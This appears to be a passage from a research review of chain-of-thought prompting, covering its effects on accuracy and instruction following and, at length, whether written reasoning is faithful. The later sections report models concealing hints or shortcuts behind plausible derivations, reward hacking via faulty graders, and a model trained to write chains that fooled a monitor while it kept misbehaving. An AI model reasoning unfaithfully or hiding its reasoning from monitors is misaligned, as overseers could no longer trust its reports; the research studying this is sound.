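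Models often did not follow the request to answer without working. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 29 open-weight models wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of questions, and about two thirds of these long answers contained reasoning. The models still wrote long answers a third of the time when a stricter prompt forbade any working "under any circumstances".

The strongest of the 36 models in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that the researchers ran with reasoning switched off. On 398 MATH-500 problems, the step-by-step prompt raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested answers and 16.0 points over its forced ones. Its requested answers were long on 79% of questions. If those were as good as chain-of-thought answers, and the short ones were no better than forced answers, the prompt could help only on the other 21%:

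16.0 × (1 − 0.79) ≈ 3.4 points

This is close to the measured 2.7, so the prompt added little mainly because the model was already writing out its reasoning. Kurtulush's much larger gains came from comparing with direct answers that were also cut short. Those gains show how much written steps help in mathematics, but not how much the instruction helps a model that would write the steps anyway.

When Ariel and colleagues reworded the sentence that asked for the final answer, some models reasoned more or less often, and their accuracy rose or fell accordingly. The accuracy of forced answers stayed between about 23% and 25%. Some of what looks like sensitivity to wording may therefore be a change in how much the model writes. Examples can also change how much a model writes. Showing the models five solved problems with only the answers cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%,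 and average accuracy on requested answers fell by 5.7 points.

### Typing errors and damaged reasoning

*Brittlebench* tested whether a step-by-step prompt makes a model less sensitive to flaws in a question. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with and without chain-of-thought, using the original questions and versions with typos, extra spaces between words, or missing common words such as "the".

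| Prompt | Accuracy on original questions | Accuracy on altered questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| Chain-of-thought | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

Chain-of-thought reduced the drop in accuracy by 0.41 percentage points. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, and it may not reflect greater robustness. The model made fewer mistakes overall with chain-of-thought, but the alterations still raised its error rate by about a third, from 6.98% to 9.36%, compared with 8.00% to 10.79% without it. The comparison excludes any question for which the software could not extract an answer from the model's reasoning, so it may miss some failures.

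To find out why chain-of-thought did not help more, the researchers had GPT-5 rate the quality of each chain from 0 to 100. Ratings averaged about 89 on the original questions and 2 to 3 points lower on the altered ones, and chains with higher ratings led to right answers more often. The researchers conclude that reasoning protects a model mainly when the alteration leaves the reasoning intact. For instance, a model that misreads a misspelt word at the start may then reason carefully about the wrong question.

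That is plausible, but the ratings are weak evidence for it because GPT-5 had the correct answer in its prompt. The researchers removed the final answer from each chain and told GPT-5 to judge only the reasoning, but it could still have marked down a chain that led towards the wrong option. Hard questions may also lower both the ratings and the accuracy.

### Prompts for hidden requirements

A step-by-step prompt might help a model notice an unstated requirement, such as the need to bring the car to the car wash. Li and colleagues tested this on CORE-100, whose paired questions differ in whether the requirement applies. They preregistered their analysis of 12 comparisons, which covered three prompts on each of four models. One prompt told the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions the goal requires, and the third to break the goal down into steps or resources.

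The table shows the change in selectivity, which is 1 for a model that applies each requirement exactly when it should.

| Model | Think step by step | List the conditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |

Only one of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, breaking down the goal produced a small gain for DeepSeek-R1, which already reasons by default. The plain step-by-step prompt made no measurable difference to any model.

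Some prompts made models too cautious. Listing the conditions hardly changed GPT-5.4's accuracy when the requirement applied, but made it 4.9 points more likely to apply a requirement that no longer held. A fourth prompt, which was not preregistered, told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. It cut DeepSeek-R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, again with almost no change in accuracy when the requirement applied.

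The answer format may have limited the prompts' effect. CORE-100 normally requires the answer on the first line of the reply. If that rule applied here, a model without separate reasoning had to choose an answer before it wrote any steps.

Two small studies of the car-wash question suggest that this order matters. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the question 20 times with each of several prompts. With no special instructions, it never recommended driving, which is the right answer. When told to write out the situation, the task, the action and the result, it recommended driving 17 times. When instead given facts such as the model of the car and where it was parked, it did so only six times. With the structured prompt, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and as getting the person there in the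 three failures.

In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, the same structured prompt never failed on its own with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 but mostly failed inside a longer one. The longer prompt, 60 lines from an interview-coaching app, also told the model to "lead with specifics" and to keep most answers short. In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. The author blames instructions that put the conclusion first, but did not test the long prompt without them, so its length may also have contributed.

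Both studies used a single question with the same right answer. Neither included a gift-card version to check whether the prompt simply made the model favour driving. The follow-up did not test Sonnet 4.6 without the structured prompt, so the perfect score may be partly due to the newer model.

### Models trained to reason

Reinforcement learning can strengthen habits that an instruction does not reliably produce, such as checking a step or abandoning a bad approach. In Gu and Chen's test with logically equivalent questions, for example, high reasoning effort helped GPT-5.4 mini far more than a step-by-step prompt did.

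Reasoning helps more on some tasks than on others. Moderate reasoning effort eliminated GPT-5's illegal chess moves on ordinary boards, but extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text in Humanity's First Exam. The reasoning models in Apple's study still failed on the largest puzzles.

The benefit of chain-of-thought is becoming harder to measure. Ariel and colleagues point out that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. Outsiders can compare levels of reasoning effort or ask for a direct answer, which the model may not give. The choice of comparison matters even for models that can be switched. The researchers tested eight of these on GSM8K. When they forced direct answers instead of requesting them, the model that gained more from reasoning changed in 11 of 28 pairs.

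### Reasoning and broken instructions

Written reasoning can lead a model to break an instruction it would otherwise have followed. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on IFEval, whose instructions a program can check, and on ComplexBench, which combines instructions that depend on one another. When prompted to reason before answering, 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval and all of them did worse on ComplexBench. Llama 3 8B's score on IFEval fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 86.5% to 79.5%.

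Models trained to reason lost much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval with its reasoning mode off and 90.2% with it on. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3, although the two also differ in training.

The researchers read the answers and found that reasoning helped with some format and vocabulary requirements, such as using the letter "q" six times. It hurt when a model focused on the content and neglected a word limit, or when it added something seemingly helpful that broke the instructions, such as an English translation in a reply that had to be entirely in another language.

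Reasoning models have more trouble following instructions when they must also solve a hard problem. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems with one to three added instructions, such as avoiding commas or ending with an exact phrase. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction on 50.7% of the problems. The researchers sorted the results of three models by chain length, and in all three, compliance was lower when the chains were longer.

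Hard problems tend to produce long chains, so that pattern alone does not show that length is the cause. Fu and colleagues therefore lengthened the chains of a small DeepSeek model by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop reasoning. The more often they did this, the fewer instructions it followed. They also trained the same model further with reinforcement learning, using different limits on output length. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens rather than about 1,000, the model followed every instruction on fewer MathIF problems (14.3% rather than 19.1%) but averaged higher on a group of mathematics tests (39.8% rather than 28.7%).

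Li, Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found no meaningful link between reasoning length and compliance. Their tasks were mostly not mathematical and probably needed much shorter chains, which may explain the disagreement.

### Which instructions gain and which lose

Reasoning can fix some answers and break others while barely changing the average score. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, switched reasoning on and off in five Qwen3 models without changing their weights or the task. On IFEval, the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction fell by only 0.6 to 3.5 points with reasoning on, but between 10% and 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail.

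The pattern of changes across types of instruction is more informative than their number alone, because almost any alteration to a prompt will flip some results.

| Effect of reasoning | Average change | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Better | +5.3 points | A total number of words, the number of times a letter appears, the number of highlighted sections |
| Worse | −8.5 points | No commas, all capitals or all lower case, an exact final phrase, a word-for-word copy of the request |
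| No consistent change | +0.6 points | Required or forbidden words, the number of bullet points, valid JSON (a structured data format) |

The instructions that models followed better with chain-of-thought require counting or coordinating something across the whole answer, which a model can plan while reasoning. Models followed instructions less well when a single stray comma or capital letter was enough to break them.

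Senthil Kumar formed these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the grouping itself could have partly produced the pattern. Four Hunyuan models from Tencent provide a fairer test. In these models, reasoning raised compliance with the first group by 11 to 20 points and lowered compliance with the second by 5 to 10. The overall effect was zero or slightly positive, so the same trade-off can raise average compliance in one model and lower it in another.

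Qwen3 dates from 2025, and none of the three studies on instructions tested the leading models of late 2026. The studies show what kind of instruction to check, but not how often the newest models would break it.

### Why instructions get lost

Reasoning may sometimes make results worse by reducing the model's attention to the instructions. Li, Yu and colleagues measured how much weight a model placed on the words of the instructions while it wrote its answer. The weight was usually lower after reasoning, and it dropped further when reasoning had made the result worse. This is a correlation, and the layer-by-layer figures come from a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

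Longer final answers also explain part of the loss, because they give a model more chances to write a comma or capital letter by mistake. When Senthil Kumar compared only answer pairs of similar length, the loss on exact-form instructions shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. It is uncertain how much length contributes, since this comparison leaves out the cases in which reasoning changed the answer's length most.

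Training may also contribute. Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually rewards a correct answer whether or not the model followed the other instructions. When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, the share of MathIF problems on which it followed every instruction fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. A small extra reward for marking off its reasoning in the required format brought the share back up to 14.5%.

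Fu and colleagues also suspected that a long chain puts too much text between the instructions and the answer. As a simple fix, they added "Wait" to the end of the chain and then repeated the instructions. Qwen3-32B followed every instruction on 59.3% of the problems, up from 43.8%. The repetition made the chain longer, so having the instructions close to the answer seems to matter more than keeping the chain short. But the fix also lowered accuracy in mathematics, from 70.0% to 63.8% for Qwen3-32B and from 51.9% to 30.0% for a smaller model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B.

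Another option is to use reasoning only where it is likely to help. Li, Yu and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model to decide, from the request, whether to use it. This raised Llama 3 8B's score on IFEval from 59.0% to 69.7%, still below the 75.2% it scored without the step-by-step prompt. For an ordinary model and a simple formatting task, leaving out the prompt may be better. Asking a model to review and correct its answer worked well for some stronger models on IFEval, and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score to 92.1%. On the more complex instructions of ComplexBench, the same review lowered the scores of 10 of 14 models.

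### Effects by type of failure

The table combines these results with those for the other kinds of brittleness.

| Failure | Step-by-step prompt for an ordinary model | Training or settings that make a model reason |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in multi-step mathematics | Helps, but adds little if the model already writes its steps | Helps |
| Illegal chess moves | Unclear | Helps, though GPT-5 still made some on random boards |
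| Slips in long procedures | Unclear | Helps up to a point |
| Sensitivity to typing errors | Helps very slightly | Untested in *Brittlebench*, which ran GPT-5 only at minimal effort |
| Contradictions between equivalent questions | Helps slightly | Mixed: a large gain for GPT-5.4 mini, no overall gain for GPT-5.4 |
| Familiar answers to altered puzzles | Unclear | Probably helps: o3 did better than GPT-4o, but they differ in other ways |
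| Overlooked hidden requirements | Mixed: a structured prompt helped on the car-wash question, but a plain one did not help on CORE-100 | Untested on CORE-100, where each model ran at one reasoning setting |
| Broken instructions about counts and structure | Mixed | Helps |
| Broken instructions about exact form | Mostly harms | Harms |

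## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

A model's chain of thought may not reveal a shortcut, because the model may recall the answer to a familiar problem and then write a sound-looking derivation. A reader who checked each line of the derivation would find no error and no sign of the shortcut. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 in 36 + 59 after adding the numbers another way.

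Faithfulness is the degree to which a written chain of reasoning reflects what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires that the steps affect the answer, that the answer depend on them and not on some hidden cause, and that the chain include every critical factor. The chain does not have to describe every calculation inside the network.

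Faithfulness is different from correctness. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. It works out that the third side is 13 cm, but copies the total, 30 cm, from a note in the prompt without mentioning the note. Every line is correct, but the chain is unfaithful because it doesn't show where the total came from. If the model instead calculates 5² as 20 and carries that error through to a wrong perimeter, the chain is faithful but incorrect.

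### Planting a hint

One test of faithfulness is to add a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice options so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. The models often picked that position even when it was wrong, which lowered accuracy by up to 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

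Reasoning models mention hints more often than non-reasoning models do. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 59% of the time and the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 7%. A larger 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues used six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time in that study, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. After reinforcement learning had taught a model to exploit hints, it mentioned them in its written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

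Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. Hints changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases, and the chain acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the earlier test. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain much of the difference.

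The grading method also affects the results. One method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each chain of thought relied on the hint. A second method searched for phrases such as "the professor said", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent the remaining chains to three LLM judges.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and judges |
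|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly every chain influenced by the professor mentioned the professor, but Sonnet classified only about half of them as relying on the professor's opinion. A chain can mention a hint, include a statement that it will be ignored, and then give an argument for the answer the hint suggested. The reader would know that the hint existed but not that it had decided the answer.

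Users who see only the final reply learn even less. In a cruder keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains and 28.6% of their replies. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains and none of its replies. Young suggests that models systematically suppress mention of the hint in their replies, but the same gap would appear if they just stated the answer there.

### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

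Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Any short account of a network's calculations has to leave things out. If the hint is missing for this reason, they argue, it should appear in some chains when the model answers the same question many times.

They adapted pass@k to measure the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B at 16 chains, while two small Llama models stayed below 50%. For hints in data tags or in black squares that marked an option, extra chains made little difference in these models. The result supports the objection for some hints, but a user who reads only one chain may still see no mention of the hint.

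Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether a chain that doesn't mention the hint can still pass on the hint's influence. They took chains that models had written with the hint in the prompt and supplied these chains alongside the original question, without the hint. The hinted answer became more probable, which shows that the text can affect the answer. It doesn't show that the text gives the real reason for the answer, because a chain that argues for option B will probably make B more likely even if the model chose B first and invented the argument afterwards.

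### Asking the question both ways round

Hints are artificial, and a model might behave differently without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary questions with the order swapped and compared the reasons models gave for incompatible answers.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have answered yes for the same reason, but it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents and answered no again. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. Each argument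 looks plausible alone, but together they suggest that something other than the stated geography was pushing the model towards no.

The researchers tested 4,834 pairs of questions about places, dates, books and films, with ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched the model's general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question.

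| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
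| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

More reasoning slightly raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate. With the smaller reasoning limit, it often declined to answer for lack of information, while with the larger one it sometimes invented reasons for a yes or no.

Ambiguous questions may fully explain the lowest rates of unfaithfulness. Earlier versions of the study reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell when the researchers removed ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs, or almost 100, are still ambiguous. That could account for all 18 of DeepSeek-R1's unfaithful pairs, but not for GPT-4o mini's rate of 13.49%.

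The cause is also uncertain. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed a fact, such as a film's release date, but used the same kind of argument. Rewording a question may lead the model to recall a different date. In a median of 18% of pairs, however, the model kept its facts and changed its argument, as Gemini did with the river. The researchers also found signs of the yes-or-no leaning inside the network before the reasoning began.

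This test can miss shortcuts too, because a model that reaches both correct answers by a shortcut will pass. Outsiders also cannot apply it to every model. Arcuschin and colleagues left out OpenAI's reasoning models because the company does not publish their chains of thought.

Some shortcuts are visible in the written reasoning. On problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students, models sometimes reached the right answer through a plainly invalid step. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning off, had to find every n for which a certain equation has whole-number solutions. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, then claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, although its written work contained no such examination. Reasoning models took such invalid steps less often than their ordinary counterparts.

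The newer *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found many more unfaithful chains of thought without planting hints. Some gave a false reason for the model's choice, while others left out an important part of the decision. Tools for examining the inside of the network did not help predict the behaviour of Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on.

### Editing the chain

Researchers can also change the chain and see whether the answer changes, as Wang, Alazali and Zhong did with their small arithmetic models. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the part they changed.

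von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the chains of nine open-weight reasoning models. They used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had already solved. They stopped each chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, made one of seven edits, and had the same model finish it eight times. Two edits were harmless: a correct step by another model, and a paraphrase of the chain so far. Two added noise, in the form of random characters or a passage from Wikipedia. The other three added a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic.

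The models usually recovered, reaching the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts on most problems. Early edits did more damage than later ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. When the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B continued the smallest model's edited chains, it recovered on 97.1% of problems. The smallest model recovered on only 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's edited chains, so the ability of the model continuing the chain mattered more than which model had written the earlier steps.

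After most edits, the models wrote more expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right". Adding "Wait" after an edit helped most when the chain had moved to another topic, raising recovery on logic problems by up to 20.5 points. However, recovery could make the chain much longer, and inserting a Wikipedia passage more than tripled its average length.

Paraphrasing reduced accuracy most consistently, even though it kept the meaning. It removed many expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the more confident style and often stopped sooner. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is important for recovery. That is plausible, but paraphrasing also changed the whole chain up to that point, while the other edits changed only one step.

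Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models school word problems, each with the beginning of a solution that the models had not written, and had them finish the solution. The researchers tested five kinds of change to these beginnings, each on 100 problems, and compared the results with those for unaltered beginnings. The most damaging change was a false equation, such as 3 + 4 = 8.

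| Model | Accuracy after a correct beginning | Accuracy after a false equation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

Larger models were generally less affected, but differences of a few points could be chance. The other changes had smaller average effects. Changing the units lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, although some questions did not specify a unit, so an answer in seconds instead of minutes may have been defensible. A false claim about what the problem's author believed lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, and missing steps lowered it by 2.2. Irrelevant remarks lowered it by only 0.4, but those solutions were otherwise intact, and the text in the published example already included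 the answer.

### What recovery from an error means

In one of the altered problems, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives half away. The planted line gives 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27, which is wrong but shows that the model was using the written step.

The right answer, 28, is harder to interpret. The model might have noticed the error and corrected it, as Gemini 3 Flash did in another problem when it called a planted figure a typo and recalculated. Or it might have worked out the answer from the question and never used the planted line. A high recovery rate could therefore mean that the model checked the chain well or that the chain did not affect the answer.

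An explicit correction is evidence of checking, but some corrections are only partly explicit. Mistral Large, for example, offered to correct any mistakes, then recalculated the figure without pointing out the error. Removing the whole chain of reasoning is a stricter test. Zaman and Srivastava took chains that did not mention a hint and replaced each one with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and as many as 72% in one, so only some of the answers depended on the chain.

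Such tests can penalise capable models, because a model that can solve a problem without writing anything will give the same answer when the chain is removed. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* raises this concern about a 2023 measure of how much answers depend on their chains. Barez and colleagues add that an edited chain may disrupt the answer simply because it is unlike the model's usual writing. The harm from paraphrasing may be an example of this.

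### Confidence that rises too early

A model that takes a shortcut may settle on its answer before it has written the steps that are supposed to lead there. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, a paper from September 2026, turned this idea into a detector called ConfLens. After each step of a chain, the software adds a marker that forces the model to start its final answer. It then measures how concentrated the model's probabilities for the next token are:

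C = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and C is closer to zero when the model is more certain. If four answers are equally likely, C is about −1.39 (using natural logarithms). If one has a 97% probability and the other three have 1% each, C is about −0.17. ConfLens plots C over the chain and takes the area under the curve, which is larger when confidence rises early.

The researchers created shortcuts in three ways. They gave the model the correct answer as a professor's opinion, trained it on questions that contained a less obvious hint to the answer, or trained it with a faulty grader. In mathematics, the less obvious hint was the question's number, which matched the answer, and the faulty grader accepted any multiple of five. They labelled a chain of reasoning as a shortcut if its answer passed with the hint or fault but failed without it.

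The table shows the chance that ConfLens gives a randomly chosen shortcut chain a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing would give 0.5. Each range covers three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

| Source of the shortcut | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's hint | 0.78–0.83 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Hidden hint | 0.86–0.94 | 0.69–0.77 |
| Faulty grader | 0.90–0.95 | 0.70–0.77 |

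ConfLens also did better than GPT-4o, which read the chains for signs of a shortcut. The two were compared on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed shortcuts and false alarms. In mathematics, GPT-4o scored 0.59 to 0.66 and ConfLens scored 0.73 to 0.95, so reading the text was a poor way to find these shortcuts.

A model can also be confident early because a question is easy. Zhang and colleagues kept only difficult mathematics questions, so their results provide little evidence about false alarms on easy ones. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities and a way to interrupt its reasoning. The researchers have not tested it on large commercial models.

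### How informative are chains of thought?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer unless other evidence confirms it. A network does many calculations in parallel, while a chain describes a single sequence. For example, a model might retrieve the stored fact that 12 × 12 is 144 and also calculate √144, but write down only one of these routes. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought, and found that 21.7% had methods or safety arguments that relied on the chain reflecting the model's computation, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

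The writer nostalgebraist published an early reply to such doubts in 2024, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. According to Arcuschin and colleagues' summary, nostalgebraist argued that other ways of explaining a model have similar problems with faithfulness and reveal less than a chain of thought does.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examines the more practical question of whether chains of thought contain enough information for developers to monitor their models. METR's experiments suggested that they might. METR compares a chain to a scratchpad for tasks that require memory or planning. If a model must write down intermediate results to solve a problem, those results will appear in the text, where a monitor may be able to read them. Most tests with hints, however, use multiple-choice questions, which a model can often answer without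 a scratchpad.

Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought can be useful for monitoring, and that a model may depend on them in hard tasks. But they note that some models also improve when they produce meaningless tokens such as dots, so part of the benefit may come from extra computation rather than the content of the steps. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which developers rewarded a model for chains that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write such chains while continuing to misbehave.

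The two positions are compatible, because METR's argument concerns tasks that a model cannot do without written steps, while Barez and colleagues object to trusting chains of thought in general. METR's argument is less reassuring about shortcuts, because a shortcut can remove the need for written steps. For example, a model that remembers a riddle's answer has no intermediate results to write down.

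Even so, chains often show something about how the model reached its answer. In Young's study, for example, they frequently mentioned the hints. Arcuschin and colleagues recommend using chains more to reject answers than to certify them. An invalid step is a good reason to distrust an answer, but a chain without errors may still not show how the model reached it.
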